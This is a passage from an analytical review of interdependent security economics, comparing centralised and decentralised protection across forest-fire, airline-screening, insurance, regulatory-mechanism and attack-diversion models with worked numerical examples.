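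If each cell has a different owner, an empty cell earns its owner nothing and protects only the neighbours. An owner therefore plants whenever the tree's chance of survival is greater than c. Runs can grow to N(1−c), or 5,000 trees, at which point the trees' chance of survival only just covers their cost and welfare is practically zero. The best equilibrium has runs of about 2,500 trees and welfare of about 2,500, roughly half the optimum. Vorobeychik and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum as the row grows. On the full grid with free planting, single-cell owners fill every cell, or all but one, and the first strike on a tree burns the whole forest.

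Between these extremes, Vorobeychik and colleagues had to use simulation, because a grid of this size has 2^16384 possible layouts. They divided the grid into equal squares, one per owner, and varied the number of owners from one to 16,384. Starting from an empty grid, the owners took turns looking for their best layout given what the others had planted, over many rounds. Lightning was most likely in the top left corner, although in some runs it was almost equally likely everywhere.

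With free planting, welfare fell only slightly while there were fewer than 256 owners, each with more than 64 cells. It then dropped steeply, to nearly zero with 4,096 owners of four cells each. When planting had a cost, the decline was gentler, because the cost discouraged owners from filling every cell.

To test robustness, Vorobeychik and colleagues kept each finished layout and moved the centre of the lightning to a random place on the grid. They repeated this 30 to 80 times and averaged the results. The single owner's layout did badly, while layouts by 16 to 1,024 owners kept much more of their original welfare. Welfare under the expected lightning was also close to the best with fewer than 256 owners, so dividing the forest among a moderate number of owners did well on both tests.

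The reason is where the firebreaks were. A single owner put nearly all of them in the top left corner and left the rest of the grid as one large stand of trees. With four owners, the one in the corner planted too densely because it ignored the danger to the other three, who responded by clearing firebreaks on their own land. With 16 owners, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly over the grid, with little relation to where lightning was expected. Neighbours also began to share firebreaks that ran across several plots. These firebreaks left room for fewer trees than under a single owner, but they also contained fires that started in unexpected places.

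An owner of four cells gives up a quarter of its land by leaving even one empty, so with 4,096 owners, only those near where the lightning was centred left any cells empty.

The comparison is unfair to the single planner in one respect, because the planner was not asked to plan for a change in the lightning. The separate owners had no better forecast, and built their extra firebreaks to protect themselves against one another. A planner who knew the forecast might be wrong could have built the same firebreaks, or better ones.

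Such insurance can require sacrificing only a small share of the trees. Suppose the planner of the row of 10,000 cells with free planting expects lightning to strike somewhere in the first 100 cells. The planner could leave every tenth cell empty there and plant all the others. If the forecast is right, about 9,982 trees survive on average. If lightning is equally likely to strike anywhere, only about 190 survive on average, because the fire usually starts in the long run of 9,900 trees. Leaving every hundredth cell of the whole row empty would save about 9,802 trees on average in either case. This second layout is therefore the better choice if the chance that the forecast is wrong in this way is more than about 2 per cent.

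Divided ownership helps protect against a planner who is confident but mistaken, which is a realistic danger, but it has drawbacks. In the simulations, the fire size exceeded in only one case in ten rose consistently with the number of owners. The single owner's layout was also only an approximation to the true optimum, so the loss from dividing the forest may have been greater than it appeared. The model's fires are also started by lightning, which is not aimed at the largest stand of trees as a strategic attack would be. In *Security and Network Effects*, Vorobeychik presents the model as very abstract, meant to give insight into complex systems and not to describe real security settings.

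Vorobeychik and colleagues also tried charging owners a fine for each tree. With one owner per cell, a small fine raised welfare a lot, but larger fines added little. With few owners, fines had no benefit and sometimes reduced welfare. Moderate division worked well because owners made firebreaks, which they did because their plots were large enough for them to keep some of the benefit of clearing land.

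### What a centre knows

An older argument for separate choice comes from the economics of federal government. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates set out the decentralisation theorem, which applies when central provision of a service saves no money and the service has no spillovers between districts. Under those conditions, giving each district the amount that is efficient for it is at least as good as giving every district the same amount. If the efficient amount of protection is eight units in one district and two in another, giving both five leaves the first with too little and the second with too much.

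Neither condition fits interdependent security well, because spillovers are what make security interdependent, and the definition of a single defender does not require it to treat all nodes alike. On the 30-node star in the previous section, the single defender's advantage came from protecting the central node and leaving the other 29 exposed. Oates's argument applies when a single defender cannot tell its nodes apart, or when the law forbids it to treat them differently.

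A central defender often lacks information that owners have. In the earlier example of two owners with different costs, a central defender who assigned the work to the wrong owner achieved less than the owners did alone. Tchuente (2025), in *Too Big to Monitor?*, summarises a model by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek of a firm with several divisions, in which decisions have to suit local conditions and also fit together. In this model, either central or local control can be better, depending on how information flows and how much coordination the firm needs.

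Protecting a network requires information about both the cost of securing each node and the node's position in the network. An owner may know exactly what it would cost to secure its own computer but not know that an attacker could split the network by removing that computer and one other. Leaving the decision to the owner therefore uses the information about cost but ignores the information about position. This makes local knowledge a better argument for decentralised defence when nodes differ mainly in cost than when they differ mainly in position.

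### What a centre wants

A fully informed centre may still have its own interests. In *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped the assumption that central provision must be uniform and modelled how a legislature would divide the spending between two districts. Under decentralisation, each district chooses and pays for its own provision. Under centralisation, their representatives choose the amounts for both districts, and all taxpayers share the cost equally.

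The size of the spillover is κ. At κ = 0, a district benefits only from what it has at home, and at κ = 0.5 it benefits equally from provision in either district. To put numbers on the model, let each unit of protection cost 1, and let a typical voter's district gain

10[(1−κ) ln g + κ ln h]

from g units at home and h units in the other district. The social optimum is then 10 units in each district whatever the spillover, with total welfare of 26.1. The table gives the units in the two districts, with total welfare in brackets.

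| Spillover κ | Separate districts | One district controls the legislature | Representatives cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 and 8 (25.6) | 16 and 4 (21.6) | 13.6 and 13.6 (25.0) |
| 0.4 | 6 and 6 (23.8) | 12 and 8 (25.6) | 10.4 and 10.4 (26.0) |

Separate districts buy too little defence because each ignores the benefit to the other. When one district controls the legislature, it gives itself twice as much defence as it would buy on its own, because the other district pays half the cost. The other district gets only as much as the controlling district finds useful.

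Cooperation between the representatives only partly solves the problem. They choose the amounts that maximise their joint benefit, but voters anticipate this. Each district gains by electing someone who values protection more than its typical voter does, because it then gets more spending and both districts share the cost. When both districts do this, they end up with too much protection.

With these numbers, a legislature controlled by one district does better than separate districts only when κ is above about 0.32, and a cooperative legislature does better only when κ is above about 0.24. Political bias is therefore a strong argument against centralised defence when spillovers are small, but a weaker one when they are large, because a district that benefits from protection elsewhere has less reason to insist on having it at home.

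American grants for homeland security show that central funds do not always follow risk. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 guaranteed every state at least 0.75 per cent of a major programme of grants to states. The minimums for the fifty states thus committed 37.5 per cent of the money regardless of where an attack was likely. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission urged Congress to base such assistance strictly on risk and vulnerability. Congress halved the minimum to 0.375 per cent for 2008 and set further small reductions for later years.

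The guaranteed minimum resembles Oates's uniform provision more than Besley and Coate's controlling district, since it favoured every small state, not only those in a ruling majority. The minimum is not evidence that the states would have done better paying for their own protection, because each would then have had little reason to consider the damage that an attack on its ports or power lines could do elsewhere.

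### The cost of running a centre

Even a well-informed and impartial centre is worth having only if it saves more than it costs to run. In the baggage model with ten airlines and a screening cost of 240, no airline screens when each decides for itself, and each expects to lose about 276.5 per trip. A centre would have them all screen, saving each airline 36.5 per trip, or 365 in total. If the centre costs more than that to run, the airlines are better off without it. A centre with a fixed cost of 1,000 would be worth having only with 28 airlines or more.

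Tchuente tries to derive a threshold of this kind for the monitoring of public services. A regulator oversees n identical units, such as nursing homes, and each unit puts in more effort when the others do. The strength of this effect is λ. In the main version of the model, central monitoring makes use of it and local monitoring does not, but central monitoring is more expensive. Its cost parameter, K_C, is greater than the local one, K_D. If φ is the effectiveness of monitoring and the regulator chooses the best amount of it, welfare is

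Local monitoring: n + n²φ²/(2K_D)

Central monitoring: n/(1−λ) + n²φ²/(2K_C(1−λ)²)

Tchuente concludes that for any given λ there is a network size above which central monitoring is better, but the formulas do not support this. The proof treats welfare under local monitoring as growing in proportion to n, when that welfare also contains an n² term. In a large network, the n² terms determine which kind of monitoring is better. If K_C(1−λ)² is less than K_D, central monitoring is better at every size. If it is greater, central monitoring can be better in a small network and worse in a large one.

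For example, let φ = 1, K_D = 1, K_C = 2 and λ = 0.2. With two units, central monitoring gives welfare of 4.06 and local monitoring gives 4. With ten units, central monitoring gives 51.6 and local monitoring gives 60. There is a size threshold, but local monitoring is better above it, the opposite of what Tchuente expects. The airline example fits that expectation because its centre has a fixed cost, which more airlines can share. In Tchuente's model, a larger network calls for more intensive monitoring, so the extra cost of central monitoring grows with the network.

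Tchuente also looks for thresholds in data on American nursing homes. The measure of failure is the number of homes in the Special Focus Facility programme, in which the federal regulator gives extra scrutiny to persistently poor performers. Tchuente plots this number against the logarithm of the number of homes in a county or a chain, and looks for the point where the line bends upwards most sharply. The reported breaks are at about 7 homes per county and 34 per chain. (The county figure is uncertain. The estimated break of 2.20 on the logarithmic scale corresponds to nine homes, while a chart of the same data gives 1.95, which corresponds to seven.)

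A bend like this would appear even if large networks were no worse than small ones. Suppose every home has the same chance of entering the programme. Going from 2 homes to 4 adds two homes that might enter it, and going from 20 to 40 adds twenty. These steps are the same length on a logarithmic scale, so the number of homes entering the programme must rise more steeply on the right of the chart. Tchuente ran the same procedure on the share of homes with non-profit or government owners and found only weak breaks. But a share does not rise automatically with the number of homes, so this check could not have detected the problem. Plotting the proportion of homes that enter the programme would avoid the problem.

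Other differences between small and large networks are also hard to interpret. In counties above the break, a home's overall rating follows the average of the other homes much more closely, with a coefficient of 0.76 compared with 0.15 in counties below it. Tchuente takes this as a sign of stronger spillovers but says that the coefficients do not measure causal effects. However, an average of two or three homes is a much noisier measure of local conditions than an average of thirty, and noise alone would lower the coefficient in small counties.

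The number of deficiencies inspectors find varies almost twice as much in large counties as in small ones, and it also rises more between inspections. Homes in large chains, however, are more alike than those in small chains, and the evidence that they deteriorate faster is too imprecise to rely on.

More importantly, the data contain no change from local to central monitoring. The same federal regulator oversees every home, whether its county has three homes or thirty. If counties with many homes do have more trouble, they have it under a regulator that is already central. To learn whether centralising helps, one would need to compare similar homes under different regulators, or the same homes before and after a change.

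## The case for separate choices under rules and incentives

As a middle course, a regulator can let each owner decide how much protection to buy, but use a rule, price or contract to make the owner bear some of the harm it does to others. This is meant to combine a single defender's concern for the whole network with the owners' knowledge of their own costs. Kunreuther and Heal discuss the main instruments using the baggage model, in which airlines pass unscreened bags to one another.

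### Fines, subsidies and standards

With ten airlines, an airline will screen when nobody else does only if screening costs less than 180.9 per trip. If it costs 185, a fine of slightly more than 185 − 180.9 = 4.1 makes up the difference. Every airline then screens whatever it expects of the others, so no airline ever pays the fine. (The manuscript has 80.9 in place of 180.9 here, which would make the fine 104.1.)

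If screening costs 240, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma and the fine must be larger. A fine above 40 is enough to make an airline screen if it expects all the others to screen. But unless the fine is above 59.1, nobody screening is still an equilibrium. A fine of 45 could therefore leave all ten airlines unprotected and paying 45 each on top of their losses.

A subsidy has the same effect on an airline's choice as a fine of the same size, but someone has to pay for it. When screening costs 240, a subsidy of 60 for each of ten airlines comes to 600 per trip. With a fine of 60, all the airlines would screen, so none would pay the fine, and each would be 36.5 better off than with no rule. When screening costs 185, a government could instead guarantee 4.2 to any airline that screened while others did not. Screening would then be safe, so all the airlines would do it and the government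 would owe nothing. The guarantee would not work at a cost of 240, because an airline would need the money even if all the others screened.

A mandatory standard requires every airline to screen. Kunreuther and Heal recommend one when there are two equilibria, since each airline is then better off if the law forces all of them to screen. The same argument holds in the dilemma range, up to a cost of about 276.5, but there the standard needs enforcement. At a cost of 240, an airline would gain 40 per trip by evading the standard. If inspectors check one trip in ten, the penalty must be above 400 to deter this. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that private inspectors could help enforce the standard, while each firm makes its own plan for meeting it.

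When airlines differ, a fine can do better than a standard. Suppose nine airlines can screen for 150, but the tenth, with old terminals, would have to pay 500. If the tenth does not screen, it expects to lose 200 and to cost the others 100. A standard makes it spend 500 to prevent a total loss of 300. With a fine of 100, equal to the harm to others, not screening costs it 300, so it pays the fine rather than spend 500. The other nine still screen, because 150 is below 180.9. The regulator gets the best result without knowing what screening costs any of them, which is the main attraction of the middle course.

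### Liability

The law could instead make an airline pay for the damage its bags do to others. According to Kunreuther and Heal, each of two airlines would then screen whenever the cost was below (p + q)L = 300. This is correct only if the other airline screens. If the other airline does not screen, it must pay for any damage from its own bags, and the first airline will screen only if the cost is below pL + (1−p)qL = 280. Both airlines are therefore certain to screen at any cost below 280, which is also the limit for a single owner. Between 280 and 300, they might both screen although it would be cheaper if neither did.

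Liability for a bombing requires proof of where the bomb came from. After the destruction of Pan Am flight 103, investigators needed many months of forensic work to identify the bag and trace its origin. Such difficulties may also lead courts to limit liability. Kunreuther and Heal cite a New York ruling that someone who negligently starts a fire is liable to the owner of the building where it begins, but not to the owners of buildings to which it spreads.

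Under a due-care rule, an owner pays a penalty after an incident only if its protection was below a set level. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) attributes this rule to Varian. The rule makes the court's task easier because the court can check whether the airline screened, but someone must first decide how much care is due. Neither rule works well if the damage is more than the owner can pay, because an airline that a single bombing would bankrupt has little reason to fear further liability.

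### Associations that refuse bags

Airlines could also make rules for themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association, IATA, could require members to screen bags and let them refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't screen. They expect passengers to avoid airlines outside the agreement. Even without an association, airlines that screen could publish a list of the airlines whose passengers and bags they will not accept.

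Refusing bags changes the game itself. An airline that screens its own bags and refuses unscreened ones is safe from both sources of danger, so screening becomes a substitute. At a cost of 185, both airlines still screen. At 240, only one does, and it protects both. To bring the other one in, exclusion must cost it more than 40 per trip in lost business. (These figures ignore the income that an airline gives up by refusing bags.)

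An association also needs willing members. Kunreuther and Heal expect airlines that cannot afford screening to resist such a rule and ask the government to pay for the screening. They say airlines had already asked for government money.

### One insurer or many

Separate insurers do not change the airlines' choices, because an ordinary policy covers the policyholder's own losses, whoever caused them. If Airline 2 does not screen, screening by Airline 1 reduces the expected claims on Airline 1's policy by only 180, so its insurer will offer a discount of at most 180. Screening costs 185, so Airline 1 will turn the offer down.

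When one airline screens, an insurer that covers both also saves on the other's claims. If both screen, expected claims fall by 280 per airline. The insurer can therefore make screening a condition of cover and reduce each premium by enough to pay for it, as long as screening costs less than 280. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a discount of 200, which would be too small if screening cost between 200 and 280.

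Insurance can also make matters worse through moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. If insurers cannot tell whether an airline screens, its premium is the same either way. A fully insured airline then gains nothing by spending 185 on screening, so the good equilibrium, in which both airlines screen, disappears. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder must bear, could restore it. But the deductible would have to exceed 925 of the 1,000 lost to make screening worth 185, leaving hardly any insurance.

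Owners who choose separately protect too little even when insurers can observe their protection and charge a fair price. Muermann and Kunreuther (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, model two owners whose losses always spread to each other. Suppose that a loss costs each owner 1,000, that the chance of one starting at either property is 0.2, and that reducing this chance by d costs 10,000d². Separate owners with full insurance reduce the chance to 0.158, but reducing it to 0.111 would be best for the two together. Each owner's premium and protection cost 309, compared with 289 at the optimum.

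Muermann and Kunreuther show that a deductible can help in such cases, because owners who bear part of the loss have more reason to prevent it. A deductible also exposes owners to risk, which they dislike. In this example, the added risk outweighs the benefit of a small deductible, but if the initial chance of a loss is 0.06 instead of 0.2, a small deductible makes the owners better off. A regulator would have to impose it, since any insurer could win customers by offering full cover. In the published version, Muermann and Kunreuther add that "at-fault" insurance, which makes the insurer of the party that caused a loss responsible for it, can also correct part of the problem.

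There is some evidence that a single insurer can do better. Muermann and Kunreuther describe von Ungern-Sternberg's 1996 study of building insurance in Switzerland, where 19 cantons had state monopolies and seven had competing insurers. The monopolies charged premiums 70 per cent lower for very similar policies, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower rates of damage. This fits the theory, but some of the difference in premiums may come from other advantages of a monopoly, such as not having to compete for customers. Private insurers have required protection too. The factory mutuals of nineteenth-century New England inspected mills before and after insuring them, and one, the Spinners Mutual, insured only mills with automatic sprinklers.

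A single insurer may be able to set different terms for different customers. Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, shows that a monopoly can reach the social optimum by varying premiums between customers, even with imperfect information about them. For computer networks, *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) proposes partial cover, with higher deductibles for users with more connections. The proposed market can exist under a monopoly insurer if everyone has to buy insurance.

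Research on cyber insurance gives little reason to expect an ordinary market to improve protection. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a survey, reports that in most models insurance gives people no additional incentive to protect themselves. It suggests that fines and rebates, compulsory insurance or minimum levels of protection may be necessary. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) notes that linked incidents can also cause catastrophic losses for insurers, and that the market may fail.

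### Persuading a few

When protection choices are complements, a regulator may need to persuade only some of the owners. With ten identical airlines and a screening cost of 185 each, an airline will screen once three others do, because it will then pay up to 187, compared with just under 185 when only two others screen. Paying three airlines slightly more than 4.1 each therefore gets all ten to screen, for about 12 per trip instead of the 41 it would take to pay all ten. The regulator can stop paying once the others have followed, because an airline will pay up to 200 when all the others screen.

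A critical coalition is a group whose decision to protect makes it worthwhile for everyone else to do so. Kunreuther and Heal call the smallest such group the minimum critical coalition. If airlines differ, its members are those whose failure to protect does the most harm to others. In their example, screening costs 85 each for Airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for Airline 3. Airline 3 is the most dangerous. Its bags destroy a plane of each of the other airlines with probability 0.3, compared with 0.1 for bags from Airline 1 or 2.

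If nobody screens, Airlines 1 and 2 are each willing to pay at most 63 for screening and Airline 3 at most 162, so nobody starts. Once Airline 3 screens, the other two are each willing to pay at least 90, and both follow. Persuading Airline 3 takes a payment of 38 (200 − 162), compared with a total of 82 to persuade all three separately. The other two could easily fund this payment themselves, since each one's expected cost falls from 433 to 85 when all three screen.

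The change can also spread in steps. If Airline 2's screening cost is 95 instead of 85, it does not start screening immediately after Airline 3, but Airline 1 does. Once Airlines 1 and 3 are both screening, Airline 2 is willing to pay up to 100, so it screens too.

Kunreuther and Heal also state that the smallest critical coalition is the cheapest to persuade, but their proof shows only that the cheapest one has no unnecessary members. Suppose that Airline 3's own bags destroy its plane with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, and that screening costs it 299. Persuading Airline 3 then costs 56. Airlines 1 and 2 together can also tip Airline 3, and persuading both costs only 44, so a regulator that looked for the smallest group would overpay.

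Tipping works only in the coordination range, however, which is usually very narrow when catastrophes are rare.

### Moving first

An owner may protect first without being paid to. If screening costs 185 and one of two airlines can publicly commit to it first, the other follows, and each pays 185 instead of losing 280. When protection choices are substitutes, as in Varian's model, the first to commit may instead do nothing. Rules that encourage early, public commitments are therefore useful mainly when protection choices are complements.

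In *Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style*, Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu (2023) compare two versions of a game with several defenders and one attacker. In one, everyone moves at the same time. In the other, the defenders all commit first, simultaneously, and the attacker observes their defences before responding. When the attacker's influence is large compared with the defenders' dependence on one another, moving first leads every defender to spend less and free ride less. Each defender can see that spending more would provoke a stronger attack.

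In other networks, some defenders spend more when they commit first than when everyone moves at the same time. To put numbers on an example from Huang and colleagues, suppose that Defender 1 gets half a unit of protection from every unit Defender 2 buys, and that the attacker harms only Defender 2. Suppose also that benefits are logarithmic and that each defender would buy 10 units if alone. The attacker would exert 2 units of effort against no defence, and adds half a unit for each unit of defence. If everyone moves at the same time, Defender 1 buys 2.3 units and Defender 2 buys 15.4. If the defenders commit first, Defender 2 buys only 12.6 units to avoid provoking the attacker. Defender 1 then loses some of the protection it was relying on and buys 3.7 units. Huang and colleagues call a defender in Defender 1's position an "exposed" free rider, and find that its extra spending can lead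 the attacker to increase its effort too.

### Letting the owners set the prices

The regulator might not need to calculate prices if the owners could reveal them. In the mechanism that Naghizadeh and Liu adapted for security games, each owner proposes how much every owner should spend on protection and a set of prices for that spending. Each owner must then spend the average of the amounts proposed for it. Its tax depends on prices that two other owners propose, so it cannot lower its own price. It also pays a penalty if its spending plan differs from the next owner's.

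In equilibrium, all the owners propose the same plan and the penalties disappear. Each owner pays the others for the protection it gets from them and is paid for the protection it gives them. The taxes add up to zero, and nobody at the centre needs to know an owner's costs or risks. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that the agreed plan is the social optimum, but they leave open how the owners would reach the equilibrium by exchanging messages.

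The difficulty is getting owners to join. Suppose ten owners can buy protection at almost exactly 0.5 per unit, and each has an expected loss of e^(−X), where X is the total that all of them buy. Without the mechanism, one owner buys protection at a total cost to itself of 0.85, including its remaining risk, and each of the others bears a cost of 0.50. With it, everyone's cost is only 0.20. But if one owner stays out, the other nine still buy nearly as much protection, and the outsider's cost is 0.056. (Naghizadeh and Liu give a different condition for opting out, a cost per unit of at least 2.72, but at that price the owner in their example would buy no protection at all.)

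The other nine could threaten to abandon the scheme if anyone stayed out, but the threat would not be believable, because each would have a cost of about 0.22 by continuing, far less than without the scheme. Each of the nine then has the same reason to leave.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) later proved in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no system of taxes can guarantee the social optimum, voluntary participation and a budget without a deficit together in every security game. Their mechanism balances the budget but may fail to attract members. The Pivotal mechanism ensures that everyone wants to take part but may need outside money.

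One of their proofs uses a star network in which protection at the centre benefits everyone. With ten owners and the same costs as above, the centre should buy 3.0 units but would buy only 0.7 for itself. It has to receive at least 0.70 to join. Its extra protection is worth 0.45 to each of the nine outer owners, or about 4 in total. But if one outer owner leaves, the centre will still buy nearly as much for the other eight. Each outer owner will therefore pay less than 0.006 to stay in, and the nine together only 0.05. The scheme falls 0.65 short even though its benefits are several times its cost.

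The result does not rule out schemes that work in particular networks. Naghizadeh and Liu find that owners will join if they would otherwise have to buy a lot of protection themselves. But when each owner's own spending protects it more than the others' spending does, the schemes come closest to working in networks where separate owners already make nearly optimal choices. Those owners need little persuasion, but their networks also need the schemes least. Where free riding is severe, the regulator must either contribute money or make participation compulsory.

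### What the regulator still has to know

To set a fine equal to the harm done to others, a regulator must estimate that harm but doesn't need to know the owners' costs. In the two-airline model, the harm is qL = 100 if the other airline screens. The table shows what happens if the regulator's estimate is wrong. A single owner would screen both airlines' bags at any cost up to 280.

| Rule | Both airlines certainly screen below | Neither airline screens above |
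|---|---|---|
| No rule | 180 | 200 |
| Fine of 50 | 230 | 250 |
| Fine of 100 | 280 | 300 |
| Fine of 200 | 380 | 400 |
| Liability for actual damage | 280 | 300 |

If the regulator sets the fine at half the true harm, the airlines will not screen at a cost of 260, although screening is worthwhile. If it sets the fine at twice the harm, they will screen at a cost of 350, although this is wasteful. Errors of this size are likely for terrorism, where nobody can estimate q well. Liability does not require the regulator's estimate because the payment depends on the actual damage, but the airlines must then judge the risk themselves.

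The regulator may also need to know each node's position in the network, because prices can make up for ignorance of costs much more easily than for ignorance of the network. In the 30-node star of Cerdeiro and colleagues, with protection at 40 per node, the central node needs a subsidy of slightly more than 11 to protect itself. Offering 11.5 to that node alone produces the single defender's plan, with welfare of 801. But if the regulator cannot identify the central node and makes the same offer to every node, the equilibrium in which all 30 buy protection becomes possible again. They would then spend 1,200 to protect a network worth 900.

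How much the middle course differs from centralised defence depends on how much the owners can still decide. A fine set just high enough to make every airline screen leaves them no real choice, because the regulator has already decided that they all will. The regulator also needs to know the airlines' costs to set the fine that low. A fine equal to the harm from not screening leaves a real choice, because an airline with unusually high costs can pay it and not screen. A monopoly insurer is closer to a single defender, since it bears everyone's losses and can refuse cover to those who ignore its conditions. All of these except voluntary agreements depend on a central authority that can collect money or compel participation. That authority can favour some owners when it sets a fine, just as it can when it allocates protection itself.

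## When protection helps others and when it diverts attack to them

A single defender would buy more or less protection than separate owners do, depending on how protecting one node affects the others. In the baggage model, airlines screen too little because each ignores the benefit to the others. Attack diversion, in which an attacker avoids a well-protected node and chooses another instead, has the opposite effect. Owners who ignore the harm to the new target spend too much on protection, and a single defender would spend less.

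### A race not to be the weakest

In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik begin with a model that has diversion but no contagion. Each of n owners has one target, worth v. Protecting it all the time costs c, and protecting it part of the time, for example with a guard who comes on random days, costs proportionally less. The attacker knows how often each target is protected and strikes the one protected least often, choosing at random if there is a tie. If the target is unprotected at that moment, its owner loses v and the other owners lose nothing.

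Suppose there are ten targets, with v = 10 and c = 5. If nobody buys protection, the attacker destroys one target, and each owner expects to lose 1. An owner who protects its target 1 per cent of the time pays 0.05 and is safe, because the attacker now prefers the other nine. But any of those nine owners can then become safe by protecting its target 2 per cent of the time, and owners keep raising their protection until all ten protect their targets all the time. An owner who then stopped would save 5 but lose 10, because the attacker would choose the only unprotected target. Full protection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it costs the owners 50 in total.

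A single defender would protect nothing and lose 10. Protecting nine targets would send the attacker to the tenth, so the defender can reduce its expected loss only by protecting all ten equally. That would cost 50 to save 10, and would be worthwhile only if each target were worth at least 50. The price of anarchy here is 5, and it rises with the number of owners, since each new owner spends another 5 while the attacker still destroys at most one target.

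Owners with several targets have less reason to race each other to protect them, because each must protect all of its own targets to send the attacker elsewhere. If two owners had five of the ten targets each, full protection would cost each of them 25 to avoid a loss of 10, so neither would maintain it. This version has no exact equilibrium, so Lou and colleagues predict the outcome from which owners would gain least by changing strategy. In that outcome, both owners protect every target 40 per cent of the time, and spending and expected losses total 26. With five owners of two targets each, the total is back to 50.

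In a more general version of the model, the price of anarchy no longer grows without limit, mostly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose every target also costs its owner 1 whatever happens. With ten owners, the equilibrium total is 60 and the single defender's is 20, a ratio of 3. With a hundred owners, the totals are 600 and 110, a ratio of about 5.5, compared with 50 in the original version. The ratio can never exceed 6 because the fixed cost makes both totals grow with the number of targets. But the owners waste as much as in the original version, 40 with ten owners and 490 with a hundred.

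### Leaving a decoy

Protection can be even more wasteful if it doesn't stop an attack at all. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang analyse a "weakest-target" game in which the attacker always succeeds against the least protected node and leaves the others alone. They have in mind attackers who want any machine they can take over with little effort, for example to send spam. Protection in this game benefits a node only by making another node the victim.

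Suppose there are ten owners, the victim's expected loss is 10, and full protection costs at least that much. In equilibrium, the owners choose their spending at random, anywhere from 0 to 10, because under any fixed set of choices the victim could escape by spending slightly more than another owner. Every amount in that range has the same expected total cost of 10. For example, an owner who spends nothing is certain to be the victim and loses 10, while one who spends 10 is certain to be safe. The owners spend 9 each on average, or 90 altogether, and the attacker still takes one node.

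A single defender would leave one node unprotected and give the other nine a token amount of protection. The total cost would be just over 10, instead of 100. Grossklags and colleagues point out that the owner of the exposed node does worse than the other owners unless they compensate that owner. In a computer network, the defender could set up a honeypot, a machine whose only purpose is to attract attackers, so that no owner's node has to be left exposed.

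Owners in this model can also limit the damage from an attack, for instance with backups, which Grossklags and colleagues call insurance. If backups cost 4 and remove the whole loss, each owner's expected cost falls to 4 and the total to 40, compared with about 4 for a single defender who backs up only the decoy. Each owner relies on backups 60 per cent of the time when there are two owners, but only about 10 per cent of the time when there are ten, because someone else is more likely to be the weakest.

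In a second version of the game, protection can also defeat the attack. All owners protect fully if protection costs no more than insurance. The single defender still prefers a decoy, unless protecting every node costs less than insuring one.

The case for a decoy depends on the attacker always striking somewhere, targeting only the weakest node, and valuing all nodes equally. If attacks are costly, as in Dziubiński and Goyal's model, enough protection can deter the attacker. Protection then helps other nodes as well, which weakens the case for cutting it.

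### The same defenders under two threats

Most networks face some contagion as well as diversion. Bachrach, Draief and Goyal, in *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, compare a strategic attacker with a random threat in an otherwise identical model. Two defenders each have a node worth 1. If a defender spends s on protection, an attack on its node succeeds with probability 1/(1+s). A successful attack spreads to the other node with probability q, and that node's protection is as likely to stop it as it would be to stop a direct attack. The strategic attacker sees both levels of protection and strikes the weaker node, while the random threat is equally likely to start at either.

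The table shows the results if q = 0.8 and each unit of protection costs 1.

| Who chooses | Threat | Protection per node | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single defender | Either | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Separate defenders | Random | 0 | 0.20 |
| Separate defenders | Strategic attacker | 0.41 on average | 0 |

Against the random threat, the first small amount of protection is worth 0.9 per unit to the defender who buys it and 1.3 per unit to the two defenders together. Protection costs 1 per unit, so, as is usual with contagion, defenders who decide separately buy none, while a single defender deciding for both buys some.

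Against the strategic attacker, each separate defender also gains by being slightly better protected than the other. They again choose their spending at random, and on average buy almost four times as much protection as a single defender would. A defender who bought none would certainly be the target and keep nothing, and in equilibrium every other amount a defender might choose also gives an expected payoff of zero. Their competition therefore uses up the full value of both nodes, which makes the price of anarchy infinite.

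Stronger contagion weakens the race, because diverting the attack to a neighbour is less useful if the damage is likely to spread back. Without contagion, the two defenders spend an average of 0.67 each, while a single defender of both nodes would spend nothing and keep the surviving node, worth 1. Adding defenders intensifies the race. Ten defenders without contagion spend about 9.4 in total but reduce the expected damage only from 1 node to about 0.6.

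Bachrach and colleagues conclude that a government should tax protection against a strategic attacker who can see it, although the usual advice for contagious threats is to subsidise it. In the case without contagion, a tax that doubles the price of protection reduces average spending, excluding the tax, from 0.67 to 0.29 per defender. The defenders still end up with nothing after tax, but the government collects 0.58 in total, which it could return to them. A subsidy would intensify the race between defenders. A regulator who takes the middle course, using prices to correct defenders' separate choices, must therefore know what sort of threat they face before choosing between a tax and a subsidy.

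Separate defenders can also spend too little against a strategic attacker. In another example from Bachrach and colleagues, contagion is certain and each defender can buy zero, one or two units of protection. If a unit costs between about 0.15 and 0.21, both defenders buy two units, although one each would be best. If it costs between 0.5 and 0.625, one unit each is still best, but there is also an equilibrium in which neither buys any.

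### How well the attacker aims

Diversion requires an attacker who notices differences in protection and can act on them. If an owner's extra spending is secret, it cannot divert the attack, so the owner has no reason to spend more for that purpose. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, study cases between a random attack and a perfectly targeted one. Their attacker chooses the probability of striking each node and faces a penalty that grows as it concentrates on particular nodes. They credit a 1992 article by de Meza and Gould with the idea that precautions can harm others by shifting an attack onto them.

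In one of their examples, two nodes are linked, and each owner pays for a probability that its node will be immune. If one owner's probability is 0.1 higher than the other's, the chance that the attack starts at that owner's node falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The owners therefore choose immunity of about 0.72, which is more than the 0.63 that would be best for the two together. (The article prints 0.66 for the owners' choice, but its equations give 0.72.) If aiming were twelve times as expensive for the attacker, the same difference would reduce the chance only to 47.5 per cent, and the owners would choose about 0.60, which is too low. Against a completely random attack, they would choose 0.59.

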